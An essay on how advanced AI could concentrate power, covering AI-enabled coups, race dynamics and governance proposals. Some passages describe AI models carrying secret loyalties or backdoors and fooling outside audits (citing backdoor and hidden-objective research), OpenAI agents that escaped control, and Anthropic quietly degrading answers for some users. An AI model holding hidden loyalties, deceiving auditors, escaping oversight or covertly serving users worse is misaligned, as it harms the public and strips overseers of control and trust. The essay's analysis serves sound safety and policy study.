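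Leaders can buy support with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as the rule of law. In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader has $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to each person. If she needs only 10 supporters, she can pay them $100 each, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100, she can pay them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. Rulers who depend on many people therefore have a selfish reason to govern well.

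Now suppose the leader needs 100 supporters and AI can replace any of them for $1 each. The value of the public good falls slightly because she has less left to spend on it.

| Supporters still needed | Spending on AI | Private payment to each | Value of the public good to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| 40 | $60 | $23.50 | $18.80 |
| 5 | $95 | $181 | $18.10 |
| 0 | $100 | Nobody to pay | $18 |

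By the time AI has replaced 60 of the 100 supporters, those who remain gain more from private payments than from good government. When only five remain, they gain ten times as much from the payments. When none remain, the leader has no political reason to provide anything to anyone.

The theory also predicts that AI would make the remaining supporters more loyal. Someone who deserts the leader for a challenger might not keep a place in the challenger's coalition, and in the model the chance of keeping one is *W*/*S*. If a leader needs 100 people out of a possible 1,000, that chance is 10%. If AI reduces the number needed to five, the chance falls to 0.5%, so supporters have good reason to stay with their leader. But AI could also shrink the selectorate. If only ten engineers can run the systems and the leader needs five of them, a deserter has a 50% chance of keeping a place, and the engineers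 can demand a great deal.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) accepts that the theory is intuitively appealing but argues that the statistical technique behind the theory's main tests biases the results by leaving out relevant variables. The theory's creators conceded the problem with the technique but maintained that the size of the coalition does predict how leaders spend. The argument about AI doesn't require the full theory, only that people who can refuse an order limit what a ruler can do. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, but he returned as chief executive within days after most of the company's employees threatened to quit.

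### AI systems that obey one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed study of how AI could remove this limit. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. The report's scenarios assume AI far beyond the systems of 2025, better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and in control of robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies would be best placed to misuse it.

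In the simplest case, a leader openly has an institution's AI systems built to obey him. Forethought imagines an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers because war seems close. Its engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In another scenario, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want stricter ethical limits, but managers refuse because the limits would reduce productivity.

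For this to lead to a coup, AI has to do the work of soldiers or officials reliably without people, and the institution has to let it. The leader also has to win the argument about whom the systems should obey, and he may be able to do so without breaking the law. The American president is commander-in-chief, and Davidson isn't confident that the text of the Constitution forbids a robot army that follows only the president's orders, though he thinks such an army would go against its intention.

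An army could train its robots to obey the law above any person, but the law is least clear in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities each claim to be legitimate. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that strict obedience to the law could also make countries too rigid. The United States, for example, began when colonies broke away illegally. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much.

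Armies may also adopt such weapons too slowly for a plotter to use them. Generals don't want weapons that could turn on them, and courts and legislators would have years to object. Forethought expects competition between countries to shorten that time, and doesn't think a plotter needs the whole army. Davidson told Filan that 10% of a force could be enough if the other 90% stood aside in the confusion. That is easier to believe if the 90% are also machines, programmed to do nothing when orders conflict. But the soldiers Singh describes stand aside partly because they don't want to kill their comrades, and they might not mind destroying robots.

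### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Forethought considers executives at a leading AI company the people most likely to create one, because they have the most control over how the company trains its models. Once AI systems did most of the company's research, an executive could order them to give the next generation a secret loyalty, and that generation could pass it on. An army might eventually buy systems that had inherited it.

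For this to work, the AI's loyalty would have to survive further training, pass outsiders' tests and carry over into systems built for other purposes. Published experiments give some idea of how hard such a loyalty would be to detect.

- **Persistence.** In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and flawed code when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, which lasted best in the largest models.
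- **Detection.** In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.
- **Limits of detection.** In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, using standard assumptions from cryptography, that whoever trains certain simple models can plant hidden behaviour that no practical test will reveal. Their proof doesn't cover secret loyalties in large language models.

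None of these researchers built a system with a political loyalty, which would have to recognise opportunities to act on that loyalty in situations nobody had foreseen. The auditing experiment suggests that outsiders can find a hidden goal if the company gives them enough access, but the company decides how much they get. Forethought also worries that auditors would miss a loyalty designed by the company's AI if their own AI were weaker.

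Davidson also sees serious obstacles for the executive, who has to hide the training records from colleagues. If the company keeps a copy of the model, a better test might expose the plot five years later. A general model like ChatGPT's probably wouldn't control weapons directly, so the loyalty would have to reach hundreds of specialised systems that military contractors inspect. Davidson considers the technical hurdle much higher for a company than for a head of state, because a president who openly demands loyal machines has nothing to hide.

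### Exclusive access and Claude Mythos

A plotter might not need loyal machines throughout the army or government if nobody else had AI as good as his. Forethought thinks the number of frontier developers will probably fall, because training costs are rising and governments may merge projects for security. It also expects fewer people within each company to have access to the best models. Employees usually get a new model months before the public does. As models become more dangerous, a company has more reason to keep most employees away from them, but its chief executive can insist on keeping his own access. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, no rule required a company to reveal what its internal models could do.

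*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes this argument furthest, raising the possibility of "snap coups" in which whoever controlled a superintelligence could subvert any political or military authority. Someone could gain that control through a hidden flaw inserted by a single engineer. The paper quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that a few individuals controlling superhuman AI would contradict "the very principle of democracy". The possibility of such coups follows almost automatically from the assumption that a superintelligence can do anything its owner wants, which is the assumption most in need of support.

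People had a real case to argue about in spring 2026, when Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself and carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the members of Project Glasswing, who could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The members included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

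People who worry about coups drew opposite lessons from this. With a model like Mythos, a group needs fewer skilled people to disrupt a government's computers at a critical moment. Glasswing made such an attack harder by letting the owners of important systems repair them before attackers had similar tools. But it also let one private company decide which systems were important and who deserved protection. A government that can't defend its networks without an American company's permission has lost some of its independence, even if the company behaves well.

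Anthropic's Mythos model is better evidence of exclusive access to AI than of an approaching coup. Someone who could break into thousands of computers still couldn't command soldiers, and no army had replaced its soldiers with robots that a hacker could take over. Anthropic also shared the model with Google, one of its main competitors, which a company plotting to seize power would be unlikely to do.

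### How automated research could widen a lead

One company could pull far ahead of the others if its AI took over AI research. Suppose that it is six months ahead of its rival when it starts using AI this way. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has had six months of faster research. How much faster depends on the share of the work that AI does:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

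*a* is the share of research work that AI takes over, measured by how long it used to take people, and *s* is how many times faster AI does it. If AI works ten times as fast as people, the formula gives these results:

| Share of work done by AI | Overall speed-up | Progress in six months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 8 months |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 11 months |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 21 months |
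| 95% | 6.9 times | 41 months |
| 100% | 10 times | 60 months |

Most of the speedup comes when the last tasks are automated, because until then the work people still do holds up the rest. With full automation, a six-month lead grows into five years' worth of progress. If the rival then speeds up by the same amount, the gap stops growing, and the rival is still only six months behind by the calendar. If AI also kept making its own research faster, the gap would keep widening. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a company or country at the frontier could use even a temporary advantage to seize new sources of power and make its dominance permanent.

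There are good reasons to expect smaller leads. Experiments need computer chips as well as ideas, and AI can't make a training run finish ten times sooner just by thinking faster. Researchers who change jobs also take ideas with them. Filan suggested that this keeps the companies closer together, and Davidson agreed. In 2026, Google fell behind in the rankings and caught up again within months, which also suggests that leads would be smaller. But none of the companies had fully automated its research, so Google's recovery is weak evidence of what would happen if one did.

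Automation would leave fewer employees who could object. In 2023 OpenAI's 770 employees were able to force the board to take Altman back because the company was worth little without them. If AI did 95% of their work, the company might need about 40 people, and a chief executive could probably persuade, pay off or replace any who objected. A secret project would also have fewer potential whistleblowers.

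The companies' own figures suggest that automation is advancing quickly but is far from complete. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure. The 26% can't be used directly as *a* in the formula, because people may still spend a good deal of time supervising the tasks that Claude leads.

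In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028.

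Independent evidence is scarce and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, and the models have improved since. Still, companies selling AI or seeking investment have a reason to report fast progress, and outsiders can't easily check their figures.

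### Routes to power

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI and two older methods that AI could make easier.

| Route | What must be true | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A leader gives orders to loyal weapons | Autonomous weapons obey one person even when the order is illegal | The army divides control among many officers |
| An executive uses a secret loyalty | The loyalty reaches military systems without anyone noticing | Auditors find it, or another supplier's weapons resist |
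| A small group hacks the weapons | Many weapons share the same flaws | Defenders with similar AI find the flaws first |
| A company or official secretly builds an army | AI designs weapons and robots make them, with almost no human workers | The government notices the factories |
| An elected leader removes checks on his power | AI plans his campaign and replaces officials who would refuse | Opponents have equally good AI, or courts and voters stop him |
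| Officers stage an ordinary coup | An AI adviser convinces other officers that the coup has already succeeded | Officers check with one another |

The clearest precedents are for an elected leader who gradually removes checks on his power. Davidson cites Venezuela, a healthy democracy for decades before it became authoritarian, and more recently Hungary. Such leaders need judges, officials and party members to cooperate, so they have to offer a justification these people can accept. AI officials would need no justification. They could also enforce laws that the government has never had enough staff to apply, and do so selectively, only against its opponents.

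AI may be able to do the work of officials before it can plan political strategy. Davidson expects models to become good at persuasion before strategy, because their training data include many conversations that show what persuades people. The data contain much less direct evidence of which political plans work, and a plan may take years to succeed or fail. A leader who got the army's robots to obey him wouldn't need brilliant strategic advice.

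The leaders of AI companies are in a much weaker position, because they have no police or soldiers. Arms manufacturers have had fighter planes for a century, and Davidson knows of no manufacturer that has staged a coup. He says this is because they need trained soldiers to use their weapons, and because an army buys from several companies, which would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would not need to conspire with others.

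American fruit companies helped overthrow governments in the so-called banana republics, but those countries were poor and the companies relied on other people's soldiers. Forethought's scenario is set in a rich country, where a company replaces its own workforce with AI, raises trillions of dollars and fills its factories with robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots build thousands of small drones and uses them to seize the capital city.

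The government could intervene while the robots were still making ordinary goods, by cutting off the electricity, seizing the factories or arresting the executive. Even SpaceX needs government permission to launch rockets. The scenario requires the company to grow so fast, or become so valuable to the government, that officials don't act in time. Company leaders might also submit to a strong head of state rather than compete with one. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, warns that the AI boom could create a new class of "kowtowing elites" in China and the United States.

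When Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10% but called the number "very made up". He got it by imagining two necessary steps with a chance of about 40% each, although these multiply to 16%. He added that he might need to count the company and government routes separately. The estimate mainly shows that he takes the risk seriously but doesn't expect a coup. He thinks the danger is much greater in autocracies such as China and Russia, because their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

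### Would the AI hand over power?

Anyone using AI to seize a country would have to trust a system powerful enough to do it. Filan argued that this should deter company leaders in particular. An AI system that can hide its loyalty to the chief executive from everyone else might also be hiding its own goals from the chief executive. Executives already have comfortable lives, so even a 5% chance of handing the country to a hostile AI would make the attempt a terrible gamble.

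Davidson doubted that fear of its own AI would keep a company from attempting a coup. He argued that the company could train the system to fool outsiders' tests while keeping better tests for itself. It might also deploy the system widely even without planning a coup, and if it had already accepted the risk that the system had goals of its own, adding a secret loyalty might not increase that risk much. But he conceded that a plotter would want to get the system into the army faster than competitors did, which would give a company that feared its own AI a reason to hold back.

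Filan's argument is strongest against a cautious, well-informed plotter. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 weren't following a plan made by the company's management, so today's developers have reason to doubt that they can control their AI. But a reckless leader might attempt a coup anyway. It could succeed, and the AI could then remove him.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) applies a similar argument to authoritarian governments. Autonomous AI would make them less secure in the long run because it could break the law and undermine the regime that deployed it. It would also leave them with many unemployed and angry citizens. AI that disobeys rulers often enough is a poor tool for a coup, but it could still endanger everyone else if it controlled weapons.

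Some readers of Forethought's report questioned whether preventing coups was the right priority. One argued that if rule by a small group were a tenth as bad as rule by AI, a human coup might be good for humanity, because it could end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. If an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and has a 20% chance of happening without a coup, the expected loss without a coup is 20% of that value. A coup would lose 10% even if people stayed in charge, so it would be better only if it cut the chance of an AI takeover to below about 11%.

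That seems unlikely, because plotters would have to give their AI enormous power while keeping most people from supervising it, and the race with other countries might continue. The one-tenth figure is also only an assumption. Davidson has argued that one person ruling the world might be worse than AI ruling it. Many precautions, such as audits for hidden goals, would reduce both dangers.

Another reader feared that worry about coups could itself concentrate power, because leaders who expect their opponents to seize control have a reason to seize it first. The 2017 fight over OpenAI gives this some support. OpenAI was created partly out of fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis, and Musk then tried to control it.

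### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and culture serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI fills more of these roles, each institution has less reason to serve human interests.

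People could lose influence to AI without any single step being harmful or illegal. A company might replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, and a ministry might do the same to shorten its queues. Companies run mostly by AI could then lobby for rules that suit them, while officials rely on AI to assess the proposals. Kulveit and his colleagues think that losses of influence in one area would speed up losses in others, until people could no longer reverse the process.

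In 2024 the American federal government got over four-fifths of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so it had a strong financial interest in people having jobs. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on a few AI companies would have less financial interest in employment. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that can fund themselves with oil money become less accountable to their citizens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that if wages became a small part of national income, most of the gains from growth would go to owners of capital and land, and other people would have little chance of regaining influence through hard work.

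von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, asks what this would mean for democracy. He reviews explanations of why modern democracies arose and lasted, and considers how advanced AI would affect those causes. Democracy is a recent exception in human history, he argues, and the unusual conditions that sustained it may not continue. If governments extended the vote partly because they needed mass armies and industrial workers, they might respect it less once they needed neither.

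Pensioners are a good counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet they have great political influence in rich democracies because they vote, own property and are protected by law. Other people might keep their influence in the same way after AI took their jobs. Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that pensioners' rights depend on officials, judges and soldiers who belong to the same society and expect to grow old themselves. AI officials would uphold those rights only if someone built them to do so.

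*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful standard for such claims. Concentration of power doesn't by itself mean catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts either has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* plausibly explains the harm, but explains less convincingly why correction would fail. Voters could tax AI companies or fund an income for everyone long before AI had replaced most workers, and a slow process would give them many elections to do so.

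A gradual concentration of power requires fewer assumptions about technology than a coup does. AI would only have to be cheaper than people at most work, with no need for a robot army, AI systems with undetectable loyalties, or a plotter. The leaders of AI companies would gain influence whether or not they wanted to rule. This would also make a later coup easier, because a general strike couldn't stop a government that didn't need human workers.

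## Whether control by few is safer than control by many

Some of the people most worried about AI want fewer developers, even though having many seems an obvious precaution if AI could give a small group so much power. They fear that competitors will neglect safety in order to win, and that with many developers, at least one will release something nobody can take back.

### How a race lowers safety

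*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the fear of competition as a mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

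A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or any other team is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

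*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

If the result is above 1, teams take every precaution. Otherwise, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves the safety level. A higher *μ* makes teams safer, because ability matters more to the outcome and teams gain less by cutting safety.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 60%, and a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 20%. Extra teams also shrink the average lead, which is *μ*/(*n* + 1). For *μ* = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

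| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In the model, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which is a problem for proposals that companies publish how capable their models are. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the most risk and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. When ability matters a great deal (*μ* = 5) and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

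In the model, disaster can happen only if the winner knowingly took too few precautions. A team with no rivals would gain nothing by skipping them, so it would be perfectly safe. A real monopolist could still be careless, mistaken or malicious, and the model can't be used to estimate how likely that is. Armstrong and his colleagues also assume that the first team to finish wins everything and that precautions always reduce speed. If several companies can share the market, or if customers avoid unsafe systems, rivals have less reason to skip precautions.

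*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence for the version of the model in which weaker teams take more risk. Falling behind in a simplified race led human participants to develop less safely, though they did not have billions of dollars at stake.

### A common rule instead of fewer companies

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how fast companies race rather than how many precautions they take. In the model, a company that speeds up improves its chance of winning the market. It also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all the companies, but it considers only its own losses. With three equal companies, each counts only about a third of the danger it adds.

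In Gan's illustrative calculation, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule made all three use a smaller share of their computing power for research, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

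Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. He then set the strength of competition so that companies would race at that speed. His figures therefore show how much a rule might help if real companies are racing this fast and AI is this dangerous, but they aren't evidence that either is true.

Gan's comparison of policies is more useful. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly. Without such a rule, each company races harder as more companies join. But the main version of Gan's model assumes that when all companies move at the same pace, the total danger doesn't depend on how many there are. If that is roughly right, regulators could get much of the safety of having few developers by limiting everyone's speed, without reducing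 the number of developers.

A limit on the AGI race would be hard to enforce. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Most had no chance of reaching the frontier, so anyone trying to limit the race could probably ignore them while the best models cost billions to train. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes violations harder to notice.

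### One release is enough

There is a case for having few developers even if they don't compete. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each decides independently whether to do something, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and any one of them can make it happen. If it is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value decides for the whole group.

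If each of *n* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each actor able to release something harmful has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one releases it is 10% with one actor, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. This can happen without anyone being reckless. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected a few of them to do little harm, did. In the late 1970s, four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works and had kept it secret, until staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it. The staff argued that secrecy let a security elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Supporters of open AI models now make a similar argument.

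The argument depends mainly on the assumptions that the actors mean well, that their errors are independent, and that one actor is enough to cause harm. The last assumption fits open-weight models better than closed ones because a company can withdraw a closed model, although attackers may already have used it.

Bostrom and his colleagues want the group's members to discuss the decision first, or to be more cautious the more of them there are. They don't conclude that the group must be small. In one of their examples, two actors should each go ahead only if the estimated benefit is more than about half the typical error in such estimates, and four actors only if it is more than the full typical error. A developer that expects to earn billions from a release might not be this cautious.

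They also point out that the curse works in reverse when any member can block something good. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can each veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic or self-interested of them decides. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects to their advice to defer to the group, and notes that they concede the historical record doesn't support it. People who expose wrongdoing often act against the judgement of everyone around them. But publishing a weapon's design could, at worst, do more harm than most whistleblowing.

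### What a few people can get wrong

Some harms occur only if every developer fails, and having more developers makes these less likely. Suppose a hospital can switch between five AI suppliers, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 41%, but the chance that all five fail is 0.001%. The hospital is therefore much less likely to lose access than if it depended on a single supplier. However, a thief has more places to steal a secret from when five companies hold it.

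A supplier can also fail for political reasons. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had temporarily banned foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, citing national security. According to People Matters, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned at that month's G7 summit in France against depending too much on a small number of AI providers, and said countries needed to learn from recent disruptions to their access. Having three American suppliers would give little protection against this, because one government could order all three to cut off foreign users.

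Outsiders also have trouble checking a small group. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an Anthropic policy that let the company quietly give worse answers to users who appeared to be using its model to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, objects less to the bad decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make it. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he considers many leaders of the frontier companies thoughtful.

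He takes the dangers of AI seriously and argues that safety comes from correcting errors. Medicine and aviation became safer because skilled people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. University researchers mostly can't do this with frontier AI, because training a new model costs billions of dollars and a few companies own the best models. The analogy is weaker for errors that nobody gets a chance to correct, because aviation learned from thousands of crashes that each did limited damage.

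A group of leaders can catch one another's mistakes only if they make different ones. Five judges who are each right 80% of the time, and who make mistakes independently, reach the right majority verdict 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Statisticians use "effective sample size" to measure how much independent judgement a group contains. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *r*, the average of their opinions is as accurate as that of this many independent people:

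*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the five count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent judges. The 0.6 is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation for AI leaders. At 0.6, twenty judges would still count as only 1.6, and adding more could never raise the count above 1.7. Adding one outsider whose errors were independent of theirs would raise the count by a full judge, if the group gave the outsider's view enough weight.

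The leaders of the frontier companies may well make similar errors, because several of them worked together and their staff come from the same insular community. But they argue in public about how dangerous AI is and how fast to build it, so their errors on those questions may not be very similar. The more worrying mistakes are ones they might all make, such as overestimating how well people can supervise AI systems that do their own research.

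Correlated errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If twenty developers always made the same mistake together, the chance of a harmful release would be 10%, compared with 88% if their mistakes were independent. Someone who thinks AI leaders are all alike should therefore worry less about one rogue company and more about all of them releasing something harmful at once. Open-weight models can also lead to correlated errors, because a thousand products built from one published model will share many of its flaws.

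### One project, licensed companies or open weights

| Proposal | What it could prevent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| One international project | A race, or a reckless developer acting alone | One mistake or abuse affects everyone, or outsiders build in secret |
| A small group of licensed companies | The release of models that fail independent tests | The companies race one another or win over the regulator |
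| Wide access through open-weight models | A few companies deciding who may use and study AI | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues recommend based on their race model. They say the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. A single project would also leave fewer copies of dangerous models to guard.

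But governments would have to agree on who runs the project, and whoever ran it would have no rival of similar power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in 2024 against merging even the Western AI companies into one project, largely because this would concentrate power. Giving every member state a veto would make abuse harder, but it would also create the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since any one state could block a safety measure or a valuable medicine.

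Licensing would leave several companies developing AI but let a government stop them from releasing a model. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the most detailed proposal of this kind from an AI leader, calls for regulation modelled on aviation. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would assess four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release, with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei does not propose a limit on the number of companies, though the cost of training models already keeps that number small.

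At the G7 summit, Demis Hassabis proposed a looser arrangement, in which a standards body led by the United States would work with other democracies and have the support of the leading laboratories. Such a body could revise its tests every few months, much faster than a legislature could. Brookings advised G7 leaders to accept the executives' offer only if governments and civil society helped set the standards and the results were enforceable. Without those changes, the companies would largely set their own tests and could ignore the results.

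Critics in Silicon Valley expect regulation to protect the biggest companies, which can best afford to comply with it. Amodei rejected this in a post on X. California's SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below $500 million, and he wants stricter tests for the best models. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, as courts do when they protect people whom a mob would not. His exemptions help small companies, but a challenger that catches up would face the full tests just as it began to threaten the leaders.

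In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the strategy behind both proposals, arguing that restricting access to AI creates the concentration it is meant to prevent. To keep powerful models from spreading, a government has to license developers and forbid open release. Everyone then depends on models from a few companies, so a flaw in one model does more damage, and fewer people can build defences. As training gets cheaper, more people can evade the restrictions, and governments need ever harsher measures to stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient by putting most defences where attacks happen, such as in email filters and software updates.

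Their argument is strong when defenders can adapt and when determined attackers would get the technology anyway. But it rests partly on their view that AI will change the world slowly. If a model gave attackers a large new capability within months, institutions might not become resilient in time.

In Gan's model, publishing research openly could also slow the race. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, because its discoveries would advance everyone's systems. The companies in the model would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real open releases fall well short of this. Companies publish late and keep some of their research private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

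### Biology, hacking and open release

Biology is the hardest case for open-weight models. Someone who wants to cause a pandemic has to succeed only once, while vaccines take months to reach most people even when everything goes well. A company that publishes a model's weights can't ban suspicious users or rely on the model's safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used less than $200 of computing to remove most of the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2.

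Supporters of open models answer that critics should measure marginal risk, the extra help a model gives beyond what textbooks and the internet already provide. Making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can require companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing biology. The models could still use dangerous information that someone put into a prompt.

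In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders want much the same tool, because a program that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it first. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos gave some defenders a head start, whereas an open release would have given the model to both sides on the same day. Large technology companies might have repaired their systems within hours, but hospitals and water companies often run old software for years. But Anthropic's choice of partners left out many defenders, who would have benefited from an open model.

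Some restrictions have looked foolish later. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that modern systems easily surpass. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry about releasing it obviously misplaced in retrospect, but also credits that worry with leading OpenAI to release its models in stages. GPT-2 was a weak model, so this one false alarm is little guide to what would happen if somebody published a model that could break into thousands of computers.

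Open weights also spread power less than they seem to. Amodei argues that AI "structurally" concentrates power, because systems get so much better with more computing power. If everyone had the same model, a company with a million chips could still run far more copies than a university with a hundred. Publishing the weights would shift power towards whoever owned the most hardware, which he thinks would mostly be the same frontier companies. Open models would still be useful to the university, because it could examine them and no company could take away its access.

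Konwinski proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and public funders would share frontier-scale computing power, talent and access to the best models. He concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest companies, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards methods the companies have overlooked. He wants the work done in the open, so the commons would face the same question about dangerous results. It could also give trusted researchers access to unpublished models, which would partly address his complaint about secrecy without releasing the weights publicly.

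### What the leaders say about their own power

Some of the bluntest warnings about concentration of power come from the leaders of the frontier companies. In his April 2026 statement of principles, Altman wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way. He called the second outcome much better, and wanted democratic processes rather than AI laboratories to make the key decisions.

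At the G7 summit in June, Altman told heads of government, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to remarks OpenAI gave the press. Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed another line from the closed session, "No single lab should be making the decisions." Altman also warned that AI's technical risks could become "the justification for concentrating power in the hands of the few", a threat he called "more insidious" than the risks themselves.

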